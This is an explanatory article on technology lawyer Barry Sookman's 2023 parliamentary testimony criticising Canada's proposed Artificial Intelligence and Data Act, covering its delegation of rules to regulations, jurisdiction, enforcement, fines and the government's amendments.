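# Barry Sookman's Testimony to Parliament on Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

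## What was AIDA, and how did Barry Sookman come to testify on it?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law. The government introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of a larger bill, C-27, but Parliament never passed it. On 28 November 2023, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman told the House of Commons committee studying the bill that AIDA was "fundamentally flawed". His main complaint was that AIDA placed duties on companies that build or run AI systems but left most of the content of those duties to regulations, which are binding rules the executive makes under powers granted by an act of Parliament.

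### The bill

François-Philippe Champagne, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill contained three new acts (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022, *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*). The Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA) would have replaced the main part of Canada's private-sector privacy law, which dates from 2000. A second act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals of the federal Privacy Commissioner's decisions and to impose penalties under the CPPA. The third was AIDA. The government had already tried to pass the two privacy acts as Bill C-11, which died when that Parliament ended in August 2021, but AIDA had no earlier version.

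Bill C-27 combined a new AI law with a privacy reform on its second attempt, and some MPs disliked the arrangement from the start. In a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, the Green MP Elizabeth May agreed with a colleague that C-27 was "three bills in one". She also pointed out that the definition of AIDA's central term referred to regulations that did not exist yet, and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?"

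The House approved the bill in principle at second reading on 24 April 2023 and sent it to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), according to the debate on openparliament.ca. In committee, members hear witnesses, go through the text clause by clause, vote on amendments and report the result to the House. An outside expert has the best chance of changing a bill's wording at this stage.

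### How AIDA would have worked

Sookman criticised the first-reading text of AIDA, which appears in the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022). Part 1 of AIDA covered the private sector and depended on a few definitions.

AIDA defined an *artificial intelligence system* as a technological system that works at least partly autonomously, processes data about human activities, and produces content, decisions, recommendations or predictions. The definition was broad because it covered systems using neural networks, machine learning, genetic algorithms "or another technique". *Harm* meant physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to a person's property, or economic loss, with no minimum severity. *Biased output* meant output that treats someone worse, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits. It excluded output whose purpose and effect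 are to reduce a group's disadvantage.

Most of AIDA's duties depended on the term *high-impact system*, which it defined only as an AI system that meets the criteria "established in regulations".

The duties themselves took up seven short sections:

| Section | Who had the duty | What they had to do | Who could fill in the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Anyone using anonymized data in a regulated activity | Set measures for how they anonymize, use and manage the data | Cabinet |
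| 7 | Anyone responsible for an AI system | Assess whether it is a high-impact system | Cabinet |
| 8 | Anyone responsible for a high-impact system | Set measures to identify, assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | Cabinet |
| 9 | Anyone responsible for a high-impact system | Monitor whether those measures are followed and whether they work | Cabinet |
| 10 | Anyone carrying out a regulated activity | Keep records of the measures and of the reasoning behind the section 7 assessment | Minister |
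| 11 | Anyone offering or operating a high-impact system | Publish a plain-language description of it | Minister |
| 12 | Anyone responsible for a high-impact system | Notify the minister of actual or likely material harm | Cabinet (what counts as "material") and minister (the notice) |

"Regulated activity" meant designing, developing, offering or running an AI system, or handling data for one, in the course of trade across provincial or national borders. Six of the seven sections contain the words "in accordance with the regulations", and under the other, section 11, regulations could set the time and manner of publication.

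Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. Under section 7, it would have to assess whether the software is high-impact, using criteria and procedures set by the cabinet. If the software is high-impact, section 8 would require the firm to mitigate the risk of bias. The cabinet would also decide what counts as adequate mitigation and, partly, what counts as bias, because it could make regulations on when unequal treatment has a "justification". In June 2022, nobody could have told this firm whether the main duties covered it or what those duties would require.

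AIDA left most of its rules to later regulations, but it did set out the minister's enforcement powers. Section 11 also listed what a public description of a system had to include: its intended use, the kinds of output it produces, and the mitigation measures in place. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* fairly described AIDA as "the first step towards a new regulatory system".

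The Governor in Council, meaning the federal cabinet acting formally, would have written most of those rules, including the criteria for high-impact systems. The minister would have written the rest, which covered record-keeping, publication and notices. By default, this would have been the industry minister, who heads Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department behind the bill.

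The minister was also responsible for enforcement and could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense, and require the company to act on the findings. The minister could order a company to stop using a high-impact system if the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that it posed "a serious risk of imminent harm". Filing an order in the Federal Court would have made it enforceable like an order of that court. The minister could also designate a senior ISED official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate almost everything to that person except the power to make regulations.

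Companies that broke the rules would have faced either prosecution, with a defence if they had exercised due diligence, or an administrative monetary penalty, which is a fine that a regulator imposes without going to court. Cabinet would have designed the whole scheme for these penalties by regulation, including the amounts and any right of appeal.

Part 2 of AIDA created three criminal offences that applied to any AI system, high-impact or not, and did not depend on regulations to define them. The first was possessing or using personal information to build or run an AI system while knowing or believing that the information came from a crime. The second was making a system available while knowing, or being reckless about whether, it was likely to cause serious harm to someone or substantial damage to their property, if the harm or damage then happened. The third was making a system available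 with intent to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss then happened. Individuals could go to prison for up to five years less a day. A reader in 2022 could tell from the text what Part 2 prohibited. That was much harder with Part 1, which Sookman went to Ottawa to talk about.

AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions, or to products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies.

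### The witness and the hearing

Sookman is senior counsel at McCarthy Tétrault, a large Canadian law firm, where he practises technology, intellectual property and privacy law. He has also written an eight-volume treatise on computer, internet and electronic commerce law. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he was appearing in his personal capacity, and its *Minutes of Proceedings* (2023) list him "as an individual".

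Sookman had already published a long critique of AIDA on his blog earlier in 2023. He went through the bill section by section and compared it with what the European Union, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States were doing. He called AIDA "a box of morphable puzzle pieces" with no picture on the box. He raised most of what he later told the committee as questions, including whether the bill lacked parliamentary oversight, whether ISED was the right regulator, and whether it was too early for any AI-specific law. He also asked whether AIDA failed the public by exempting government uses of AI, but his opening statement to the committee did not include this point. Before he appeared, he sent the committee's clerk several of his articles. He was still publishing that week, and one MP had read his piece from three days earlier about a British AI bill.

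The hearing was the committee's 99th meeting of that Parliament, and each of the three witnesses had five minutes for a statement before questions. According to the official transcript, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023), Sookman attended in person and the others by video. Elizabeth Denham, a former UK information commissioner, spoke for the Information Accountability Foundation. She concentrated on privacy and wanted stronger protection for children and more enforcement power for the regulator. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, spoke for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund. Like Sookman, she concentrated on AIDA, and she wanted it separated from the bill and "wholly revisited", but her reasons differed from his. She thought its definitions of harm and bias were too narrow because they missed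 harm to groups.

The chair, Joël Lightbound, said the committee was "nearing the end of the privacy part" of its study, and many of the questions were about privacy, which was awkward for anyone who had come to talk about AI. Before asking Sookman a question about AIDA, the Conservative MP Rick Perkins acknowledged that "we're talking about privacy". Shortly after 5:15 p.m., Perkins used the rest of his turn to move a motion on an unrelated matter, and the debate on it ended that session's discussion of the bill.

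Sookman also gave evidence on the privacy half of the bill. Another Conservative, Ryan Williams, had suggested that the CPPA's "legitimate interest" exception was too broad. It would have let a company collect or use personal information without consent if the company's interest outweighed any potential adverse effect on the person and a reasonable person would expect the collection or use. Sookman thought the exception was too narrow. Unlike its European counterpart, he said, it did not cover disclosing information, so search engines and AI companies would either be unable to operate in Canada or would operate outside the law. He was right about the wording, since the clause says only "collect or use". He also said that the new tribunal could reverse the Privacy Commissioner only on an error of law and had "no power to do anything" about mixed questions of fact and law. That was an overstatement,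 because section 103 of the CPPA allowed the tribunal to intervene on those questions for "palpable and overriding error". That standard is hard to meet, however, so his broader concern about weak appeal rights was still valid. On copyright, which the bill did not address, he said that training an AI model on protected works involves copying them and is infringement on its face, unless it qualifies as fair dealing, the Canadian exception that allows some uses without permission. The government was consulting at the time on whether to add an exception for text and data mining, but Sookman thought existing law already set an adequate standard.

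### The missing amendments

Before any witness spoke, Perkins raised a point of order to ask where the government's amendments to AIDA were. The government had promised to table them before the committee turned to that part of the bill. Lightbound said he would follow up with the department.

The committee had been waiting two months for the amendments. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) set out the sequence in the letter that came with them. Champagne, the minister, had told the committee on 26 September that he was open to changing both the CPPA and AIDA. Two days later, the committee passed a motion calling for the drafts. On 3 October he sent an overview of the amendments but not their text. On 17 October the committee asked for the full CPPA amendments and agreed to wait for the AIDA ones until its AIDA hearings began.

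Sookman had only the original bill and that October overview to go on. The overview announced changes in five areas: which systems would be high-impact, alignment with other countries' rules, who is responsible for what along the chain from developer to user, general-purpose systems, and the role of the AI and Data Commissioner. That autumn, the law firm Dentons told its readers that AI systems making employment decisions, including on recruitment and pay, would count as high-impact. Sookman mentioned health care, content moderation, courts and police work among the other fields in the letter, and he was pleased to see courts and criminal investigations there. But he called its description "amorphous". The letter listed the fields the government meant to start with but didn't explain what made a system high-impact or how the government would choose further fields.

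Brian Masse, a New Democrat, asked Sookman how well anyone could prepare to testify under these conditions. Sookman replied that he did not envy the committee and that its predicament was "a microcosm" of the public's. He expected the text to arrive at the last minute, leaving a couple of weeks to study it.

The text of the amendments appeared almost at once. In *AIDA*, a blog post published the day after the hearing, Sookman (2023) noted that he had appeared one day before the minister released them. But according to *Bill C-27* (2023), a bulletin from the law firm Fasken, Champagne presented the text to the committee on 28 November, the day of the hearing, and the covering letter bears the same date. Both accounts can be true. At around half past four that afternoon, Masse and Sookman were still discussing amendments that neither had seen, so the letter probably reached the committee later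 that day and the public on the 29th. The new text included a list of high-impact classes and criteria for changing that list, which Sookman had just told MPs he could not find.

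## Why did he call AIDA unintelligible and an affront to Parliament?

Sookman began his five minutes by listing what any law on a technology like AI should do. It should protect the public from significant risks and promote innovation. It should be intelligible, so that MPs and ordinary people could tell what the government was regulating and how. It should respect the division of powers between Ottawa and the provinces, as well as parliamentary sovereignty, the principle that the elected legislature is the supreme maker of law within the constitution. Finally, it should set up efficient and accountable regulation. According to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, he said that AIDA "either fails or its impact is unknowable in every respect".

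Sookman argued that nobody could tell whether AIDA would protect the public or slow innovation, because the rules that would settle the matter did not exist. IT World Canada reported him as saying that the bill fails to protect the public and hinders innovation, which is a stronger claim than he made. He objected that companies could be fined up to $10 million or 3% of gross revenues for breaking regulations that nobody had written yet. Several of his tests therefore depend on whether the bill is intelligible, and his evidence was strongest on that point.

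### The robot vacuum and the flower pot

In his January 2023 blog post, Sookman wrote that AIDA could regulate everything from dangerous robots to a robot vacuum cleaner that knocks over and breaks a flower pot. He did not repeat this example to the committee, but it's a good way to test the bill. Suppose you make the vacuum and want to know whether AIDA's main duties apply to you.

The robot vacuum steers itself, so it works at least partly autonomously. If it maps a home and learns when people are out, it probably processes data about human activities, and it makes decisions. So it is probably an AI system. (Sookman thought that even basic cruise control would be one.) It can also cause harm, because a broken pot is damage to a person's property and AIDA's definition of harm had no minimum. But you could not tell whether it was a high-impact system, because that depended on criteria in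 regulations that did not exist.

Sookman went further than the text allows when he wrote that any "scintilla" of potential harm would be enough to trigger regulation. A system would have been high-impact only if it met the cabinet's criteria, which the cabinet might have set sensibly. Some of AIDA's other provisions had their own thresholds, such as the duty to report only "material" harm. He could fairly have said that nothing in the act would have stopped the cabinet from covering the vacuum, in which case section 8 would have required you to mitigate the risk to flower pots.

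Sookman's best comparison was with the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act. Like AIDA, that act leaves a great deal to regulations, and Sookman counted more than 35. But it defines a "danger to health or safety" as an unreasonable hazard that could reasonably be expected to kill someone or harm their health. Anyone reading the act can see that a broken flower pot falls outside that definition. So people can know roughly what a law covers even when it leaves the details for later.

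### Why he wanted Parliament to decide

Sookman told the committee that AIDA was "an affront to parliamentary sovereignty" and a dangerous precedent. He asked whether "fiat by regulation" would come next for quantum computing, blockchain or the climate crisis. The version of his remarks on his blog includes a sentence, absent from the transcript, that describes AIDA as regulation "with no Parliamentary control". That overstates the point, because a joint committee of the Commons and Senate reviews federal regulations and can start a procedure to revoke them. But the joint committee mostly checks whether regulations are lawful and properly drafted, not whether they are good policy, so its review would not have met his concern.

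He was concerned that the missing parts of AIDA were political choices. In the January post, he pointed out that the government could designate the systems that spread harmful content online as high-impact. It would then be regulating online speech through AIDA while it was struggling to find agreement on a separate law about online harms. He raised a similar worry about the use of copyright works in generative AI. He also thought the public would have less say, because people might get 60 days to comment on draft regulations, whereas a bill goes through debates and committee hearings.

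In a later post, Sookman compared AIDA to an imaginary law that replaced the Income Tax Act with a shell and let the revenue minister decide who pays tax, what counts as income and which deductions to allow. The tax agency could also fine people, with no right of appeal to the courts. He wrote that nobody would accept this, even if the government published a document explaining what it hoped to achieve. The analogy shows what bothered him, but it is a bit unfair, since Canada would be giving up a detailed tax law and had no AI law to give up.

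### Was this a legal objection?

Sookman wrote in January 2023 that AIDA's delegation of power was not "necessarily unconstitutional", because the Supreme Court of Canada had recognised that Parliament has broad powers to delegate. He then cited several authorities on the dangers of delegating too much, but they support his argument less than he suggests.

The oldest is *Hodge v. The Queen* (1883). Ontario's legislature had allowed local licence commissioners to make rules for taverns. A Toronto tavern keeper, convicted of letting people play billiards after hours, argued that a legislature could not delegate its powers. The Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, disagreed and held that a legislature acting within its own field could entrust rule-making to a body it had created. It reasoned that without that option, an attempt to provide for "varying details and machinery"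 might become oppressive or fail completely. Sookman quoted these words as if they warned against delegating authority without enough detail, but the Privy Council was defending delegation.

He took the quotation from Justice Suzanne Côté's dissent in the *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), in which three provinces challenged the federal carbon price. The carbon pricing act let the cabinet decide where the federal price would apply and amend parts of the act by regulation. Six of the nine judges upheld the act and held that Parliament could delegate these powers. Côté thought the powers left the cabinet without meaningful limits and were unconstitutional. She argued that legislatures debate contentious policy in the open, with more public scrutiny and input than executive bodies have. Her reasoning is very close to Sookman's view of AIDA, but because it comes from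 a dissent, it is not the law.

The case does help Sookman in one respect, because the law that the majority upheld gave the cabinet more guidance than AIDA did. The carbon pricing act required the cabinet to treat the strength of a province's own carbon pricing as the primary factor in its decision, while AIDA, as first introduced, gave the cabinet no factors for deciding what was high-impact. A challenger could have used this difference to argue that AIDA's delegation was invalid. But the majority did not make such guidance a condition of a valid delegation, so the challenge would probably have failed.

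Sookman also cited the United States, where Congress must give an "intelligible principle" to guide anyone to whom it delegates power. US courts derive this rule from the American constitution, which gives legislative power to Congress, and Canada has no equivalent. The American test is also easy to pass. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), which Sookman cited for the test, the Supreme Court upheld the delegation. According to the lead opinion, the Court had found delegations excessive in only one year of its history, 1935.

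So his objection was one of democratic principle. Sookman disliked that elected members would vote once on a bill that settled very little and then have no vote on the rules that mattered. He doesn't seem to have thought that AIDA was unlawful. In law, Parliament exercises its sovereignty when it delegates power, and it can take the power back by amending or repealing the act.

### The provinces

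His doubt about provincial jurisdiction was a legal one, because courts strike down federal laws that intrude on provincial powers. AIDA relied on Parliament's power over international and interprovincial trade, which limited Part 1 to cross-border business. Sookman thought this limit would exclude very little, since companies offer most AI products across borders or through the cloud. Parliament had never tried to regulate a single technology found everywhere, such as electricity or the microchip, and he saw "real questions" about how the Supreme Court would treat AIDA.

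Sookman developed the point in December 2023, after the government published its amendments. The systems it now proposed to cover included those used in employment, health care and services, which are often provincial matters. He also suggested that AIDA's lack of a threshold for harm might weaken the case for a national law, because the act could apply to products that posed no likely danger. He acknowledged, however, that Parliament had used its trade power for broad schemes such as competition law, and had been extending its reach over digital technology through privacy and anti-spam laws.

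Thomasen, the law professor who testified with him, saw a different constitutional difficulty. She said AIDA seemed to rest partly on the federal power over criminal law. Criminal penalties should apply only above a high threshold, but she wanted the act to address as many harms from AI as possible. She admitted that this tension would be hard to resolve.

No court ever considered these questions. A court would have struggled to do so without seeing the regulations, because whether they stayed within federal jurisdiction might have depended on how broad they were.

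### The two remedies he took from a British bill

Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked Sookman what Canada could learn from a private member's bill on AI in the United Kingdom. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced the bill in the House of Lords six days earlier. Sookman (2023) had already called it "a model agile law" in *UK AI Regulation Bill*. He now recommended two of its features to the committee.

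One of Sookman's recommendations was a parliamentary vote on regulations. He explained that ministers would write the regulations, but some would take effect only after both Houses approved them, and either House could annul the rest. He called this "a brilliant approach to solving the problem of parliamentary sovereignty". His other recommendation was to put guiding principles in the act. The British bill's principles covered safety, transparency, testing and equality law, and required burdens on business to be proportionate to the benefits. He said this proportionality requirement was "completely missing" from AIDA.

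The UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* is weaker on both points than his account suggests. Under clause 8, both Houses would have to approve regulations that set up or change a new AI Authority, change the guiding principles, or create offences, fees or fines. But the main duties on businesses were in clauses 4 and 5, which required companies to appoint an AI officer, keep records of their training data, label their products and submit to audits. Regulations on those subjects would normally become law without a vote unless one of the Houses annulled them. This is still more control than AIDA offered, but Parliament would not have had to approve most of the rules that companies would have to follow. Where it did vote, it could accept or reject a regulation but not amend it.

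The principles had a similar weakness. Clause 2 said that the AI Authority "must have regard to" them, but it did not place the same duty on the ministers who would write the regulations. Ministers could also rewrite the principles if both Houses agreed. In its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023), published two weeks after Sookman testified, the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee described the bill as "a framework bill that leaves much of the detail" to ministers and warned the House that they would have wide powers to rewrite significant parts of it. Sookman had made much the same complaint about AIDA. The committee did allow for the fact that private members have no government drafters to help them.

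Denham, the former UK information commissioner, had not studied the bill, but she told Lemire that the UK government preferred to support existing regulators instead and was taking a "wait and see" approach. The bill passed its third reading in the Lords on 10 May 2024, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, but fell when Parliament closed for that summer's general election. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, but by August 2026 this second version, the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025), had not got beyond its first reading.

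Parliamentary approval may still be a good idea, and Denham gave a better example of it later in the hearing. The UK Parliament had passed a one-line requirement for a code to protect children online. Her office spent two years writing the code and held 57 round tables with industry, parents, psychologists and children. The code then went back to Parliament for approval, so legislators had a say over the final version even though the original requirement was less detailed than AIDA.

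### The government's case for flexible rules

The government wanted AIDA to be "agile", a word used in the bill's preamble. It explained why in a companion document, which Sookman summarised before attacking its reasoning. According to the document, AIDA would fill gaps between existing laws and hold AI systems to the safety and human rights standards that Canadians already expected. Regulations could treat designers, developers and operators differently. They would take two years to complete: six months of consultation, a year of drafting, three more months of consultation and three months to finish. AIDA would not come into force before 2025.

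The document also gave some idea of what "high-impact" would mean. The government would consider factors such as the severity of possible harm, the scale of a system's use, whether people could realistically opt out, and whether another law already dealt with the risk. The document's examples included systems that screen people for jobs or services, biometric systems, and systems that recommend online content.

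Sookman never really dealt with a good argument for flexibility. The government introduced AIDA in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A detailed list in the original bill would probably have barely covered chatbots, and Parliament might have needed years to update it. Thomasen was also comfortable leaving more to regulations. She too complained that the bill did not define "high-impact system", but if Parliament would not rethink the whole law, she wanted it to drop the term and let regulations develop differently for different systems.

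Sookman replied that the companion document had no legal force, so a later minister could ignore every factor in it. He was right, and the need for flexibility doesn't explain why the factors were left out of the bill. The draft EU AI Act let the European Commission add new kinds of high-risk systems, but only if they posed at least as much risk as those already on its list. Parliament could have written a similar test into AIDA and still left the list open.

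### What the amendments changed

The government moved some way towards this in the amendments that Champagne sent to the committee on the day of the hearing. They added a schedule of high-impact uses, including:

- decisions about employment, from recruitment to termination
- decisions about who gets a service, of what type and at what cost
- moderating and prioritising online content
- health care and emergency services
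- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- assistance to police and other peace officers.

A new section 36.1 let the cabinet add, change or delete classes by regulation. Before doing so, it had to consider the risk of adverse impacts on individuals, society and the economy; how severe and widespread those impacts would be; the social and economic circumstances of the people affected; and whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the use adequately.

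In his December post, Sookman called the factors "a significant improvement", but he thought they did little to limit the cabinet because they were factors rather than conditions and the section did not specify how much weight each should have. The cabinet could regulate a system even if it found that another law already regulated it adequately. The factors also left out innovation, trade and what Canada's trading partners were doing. They did not apply to the uses already in the schedule, which counted as high-impact whether or not they posed any risk of harm. He thought the employment class could cover almost any AI tool an employer used.

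He was right that a duty to consider something is weaker than a condition. A court can strike down a regulation if the cabinet ignored a factor that the act told it to consider, but it would be unlikely to overrule the cabinet for weighing the factors badly. However, the British bill Sookman had praised a few weeks earlier had the same flaw, since "must have regard to" is no more binding than "must take into account". The EU's minimum level of risk was a condition, so it would have been a better model for his argument.

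The amendments also dealt with much of the flower-pot problem, because a company could have checked the listed classes to see whether the high-impact duties applied to it. They would have applied to a company selling software to rank job applicants, but not to the maker of a robot vacuum unless the cabinet added a class that covered it.

Sookman's remaining complaint was that the cabinet would still settle such a company's key obligations by regulation. Section 36.1 guided the cabinet only in choosing what to cover, he wrote, and the act contained no principles for deciding how strict or costly those obligations should be. Sookman (2024) made the same criticism the following June in a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, writing that Parliament would neither make nor guide the essential decisions about how to regulate AI.

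## Who did he want to regulate AI, and what did he fear AIDA would cost?

Sookman also objected to who would hold all these powers. According to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, he said that ISED would both make and enforce the regulations, which would produce "a bloated and unaccountable bureaucracy" inside the department. His point mostly holds. The industry minister would have run enforcement and written some of the regulations, though the cabinet would have made most of them.

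ISED also has the job of promoting Canadian industry, including AI companies. The guide that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry sent with the amendments acknowledged that some people saw a conflict of interest between enforcing AIDA and the department's economic priorities.

In his January 2023 post, Sookman admitted that Canada regulates food, drugs and dangerous consumer products in a somewhat similar way. But he wrote that those laws have clearer definitions and that AI would be used in far more places. He also doubted that ISED could do the work, and told the Conservative MP Brad Vis that the department lacked the expertise. He gave no figures on its staff or skills, and most of the bodies he preferred probably lacked the expertise in 2023 too.

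### The hub and the spokes

He wanted Canada to use a hub-and-spoke model instead. A central body (the hub) would set standards and policies, coordinate regulation within Canada and internationally, and deal with any gaps. Existing regulators (the spokes) would make and enforce the rules in the fields they already knew. He told the committee that the UK and the United States were taking this approach. Denham agreed that the UK was. She also described a recent US executive order that required every government agency to follow a set of AI principles.

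Sookman went through the government's list of AI uses and said which minister or department should regulate each. The justice minister should handle courts, police, human rights and content moderation, the labour minister should handle employment, and the health department should handle health care. This would have divided the work but done nothing for parliamentary sovereignty, because several ministers would have made rules without a vote in Parliament, instead of one minister and the cabinet as under AIDA.

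He made the case more fully in December 2023, after he had read the amendments. The amended AIDA would have applied to a bank that used AI to decide who gets a loan, because it covered decisions about services. But the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) already supervises banks, and Sookman argued that it knew far more about them than ISED did. If OSFI wasn't regulating a bank's AI well enough, he thought the government should give it better tools and more knowledge. He wrote that ISED would have to hire huge numbers of people and teach them about one industry after another.

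This is a good argument, but he overstated what AIDA would have done. He wrote that ISED could "take over" the regulation of banks, and that stricter rules for medical devices would have to shift from Health Canada to ISED. AIDA took no powers away from OSFI or Health Canada. Banks would have had two regulators, which is a drawback, but a smaller one than losing the regulator that understood them. The amendments also left medical devices off the initial list because Health Canada already regulated them.

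Sookman accepted that banking and health regulators don't know much about AI, and said the government should build up the expertise inside each of them. That would have been expensive too. Under AIDA, ISED would have had to learn about banking, health care and policing, but under his approach a dozen regulators would have had to compete for the same AI specialists. He assumed that it's easier to teach a bank regulator about AI than an AI regulator about banks, which may be right, but he offered no evidence for it. A hub with its own technical staff could have helped, though he described its role as standards, policy and coordination.

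### Leaving discrimination to the Human Rights Commission

His proposal was weakest on discrimination. He told the committee that algorithms discriminate partly because they learn from data that people already use in other settings, so the problem is wider than AI. He therefore wanted the Canadian Human Rights Commission to deal with discrimination by both people and algorithms. "We don't need to solve this problem with AIDA," he said, because the Canadian Human Rights Act gave "ample authority" to make extensive regulations.

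Sookman himself had explained in January why this wasn't so. In the private sector, that act applies only to federally regulated companies such as banks and airlines. The regulations he described under it covered how to investigate complaints. The act had no administrative monetary penalties and lacked some of AIDA's tools for gathering information and making companies report on themselves. He recommended changing the act to fix these problems and asking the provinces to make similar changes to their own laws.

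If a bank uses a firm's software to rank job applicants, federal human rights law applies to the bank. If an Ontario grocery chain uses it, Ontario's Human Rights Code applies. In both cases an investigation would usually start with a complaint, and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved. AIDA would have made the firm that built the software deal with bias too. Parliament could have tried to extend the federal commission's reach to the firm and the grocery chain, but that would have raised the same doubts about provincial jurisdiction that Sookman had raised about AIDA.

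Some systems also don't fall under any single regulator. People can use the same chatbot to ask about a rash, rewrite a CV and choose a mortgage. The government said it wanted AIDA to fill gaps like this between existing laws. Sookman told MPs that the central body he proposed should have "a mechanism" for gaps, "if there are any", but he didn't describe it. To make binding rules for whatever no other regulator covered, that body would have needed some of the powers he didn't want ISED to have.

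### Could the commissioner shut down a business?

Sookman correctly told the committee that the AI and Data Commissioner would not be accountable to Parliament in the way that the Privacy Commissioner is. The law firm Blakes explained that the Privacy Commissioner is an independent agent of Parliament, whereas the AI commissioner would have been part of the ministry.

He also said that the commissioner had "the power to shut down businesses and to levy substantial fines". The bill doesn't support this. The stop order was a ministerial power that the commissioner could use only if the minister delegated it. It applied to a single dangerous high-impact system, and the company could continue its other work, though for a start-up with one product the order might have had the same effect as closing the business. Courts would have imposed fines after a conviction, and the bill left open whether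 the commissioner could impose administrative penalties.

He was more careful in his complaint about the courts, saying that the commissioner was not subject to "any express judicial oversight". The word "express" matters because a company could still have asked the Federal Court for judicial review of a stop order, even though AIDA gave no right to appeal. Judicial review is available against most federal decisions, whether or not an act mentions it. The court could have suspended the order while it considered the case, and cancelled it if it was unlawful or unreasonable.

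But judicial review is usually weaker than an appeal. Since the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), courts normally ask only whether the official's decision was reasonable. If an act provides an appeal on questions of law, the court decides those questions for itself. So a company that thought the minister had misread the word "harm" would have had to show that the reading was unreasonable, which is harder than showing it was wrong. Sookman recommended a right of appeal on questions of law and mixed questions of law and fact, which would have been a modest and useful change.

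The amendments gave the commissioner a bigger role. Under the new text, the commissioner (and no longer the minister) would have had the power to:

- demand a company's written plan for managing its AI risks
- order or carry out an audit, which could include entering business premises and testing systems
- share information with other regulators, including OSFI and the health and transport ministers, and make arrangements to help them
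- publish a yearly report on how AIDA was working.

The minister could ask for an audit, but the commissioner had to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. Sookman wrote that the amendments did "nothing to realistically make" the commissioner independent of ISED. That's a little harsh, since the duty to refuse was a real limit on the minister. But the commissioner was still an ISED official chosen by the minister, who would have had the commissioner's powers if nobody was chosen.

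The minister also kept the power to order companies to fix problems or stop, and the amendments widened it. After an audit, the minister could order a company to withdraw an AI system that could not be made to comply with the act, even if it posed no imminent danger. So Sookman's remark about shutting down businesses was more accurate after the amendments than when he made it, although the power belonged to the minister.

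The government said the changes would make the commissioner "a central hub on AI regulation". This differed from what Sookman was asking for, because the other regulators could get information and help from the commissioner, but AIDA gave them no power to make its rules.

### What the fines came to

Sookman complained to MPs about "mammoth fines against both small and large businesses". In January he had listed the main fine as up to $10 million "and 3%" of gross global revenue, which could suggest that a court might add the two. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets out the whole act with the government's changes marked. Under section 30, the maximum was the greater of the two amounts, with the percentage based on the company's revenue in the financial year before sentencing.

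That applied to prosecution by indictment, the more serious of two procedures. Under the less serious one, summary conviction, the maximum was the greater of $5 million and 2%. Here is what this would have meant for two imaginary companies:

| | Small firm with $2 million in revenue | Large firm with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3% of revenue | $60,000 | $1.5 billion |
| AIDA maximum, on indictment | $10 million | $1.5 billion |
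| AIDA maximum, on summary conviction | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Usual maximum under the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, on indictment | $5 million | $5 million |

The rule was much tougher on small firms than "3% of revenue" suggests. The percentage only mattered for companies with more than about $333 million in revenue. Every company below that faced the same $10 million maximum, which was five years' revenue for the small firm.

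These were maximums, and a court would probably have imposed far less on a small firm for a first lapse. A firm could also avoid conviction by proving due diligence, meaning that it took reasonable care to prevent the breach. This answers some of Sookman's worry about honest companies, but a company can't take care to meet duties that nobody has defined.

Sookman wanted AIDA's fines to match those in consumer product law. For the large firm in the table, AIDA's maximum was 300 times higher, and he asked why an AI product should be treated so differently from other products that can injure people. One answer is that $5 million is trivial for a company with $50 billion in revenue. His comparison also included the Food and Drugs Act, which weakens his case. Under that Act, a company that causes a serious risk to people's health faces a fine at the court's discretion, with no fixed maximum, so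 Canadian law already allowed very large fines for the most dangerous conduct. His better point was that AIDA applied its high maximum to any breach of its main duties, including poor record-keeping.

Denham thought people paid too much attention to fines. Speaking about privacy law, she said a big company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, and that orders to stop processing data or to delete it work better. She wanted regulators to have more of the kind of power that worried Sookman.

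### A "middle country" ahead of its trading partners

Sookman's economic argument began with Canada's size. He called Canada a "middle country" and said it was risky to move ahead of its main trading partners with a law that might not fit with theirs. A Canadian start-up would have to spend money complying with rules that its foreign competitors didn't face. He said many of these companies are small and can't afford to "sit down with lawyers" and work out a difficult law. Some founders would move to the United States and take the jobs and income with them.

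He was also worried about access to technology. Canadian AI companies depend heavily on American models such as those behind ChatGPT. If AIDA made those models too troublesome to offer in Canada, the companies building on them would suffer, and so would every other business that wanted to use AI. He thought the country should rely on voluntary codes, with careful rules for very high-risk uses.

In January, Sookman had also argued, citing the economist Ajay Agrawal, that companies that enter a market late may never catch up. Early entrants collect data, use it to improve their systems, attract more users and then collect more data. If latecomers can't catch up, a law that delayed Canadian companies for a few years could cost far more than a few years' growth.

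Most of this was prediction. His main evidence was a survey about the EU's draft AI Act, in which half of the start-ups feared the law would slow AI innovation in Europe and most of the venture capital firms expected it to make European start-ups less competitive. The survey recorded what companies expected from a different law that wasn't yet in force, and companies have an interest in opposing rules that would cost them money.

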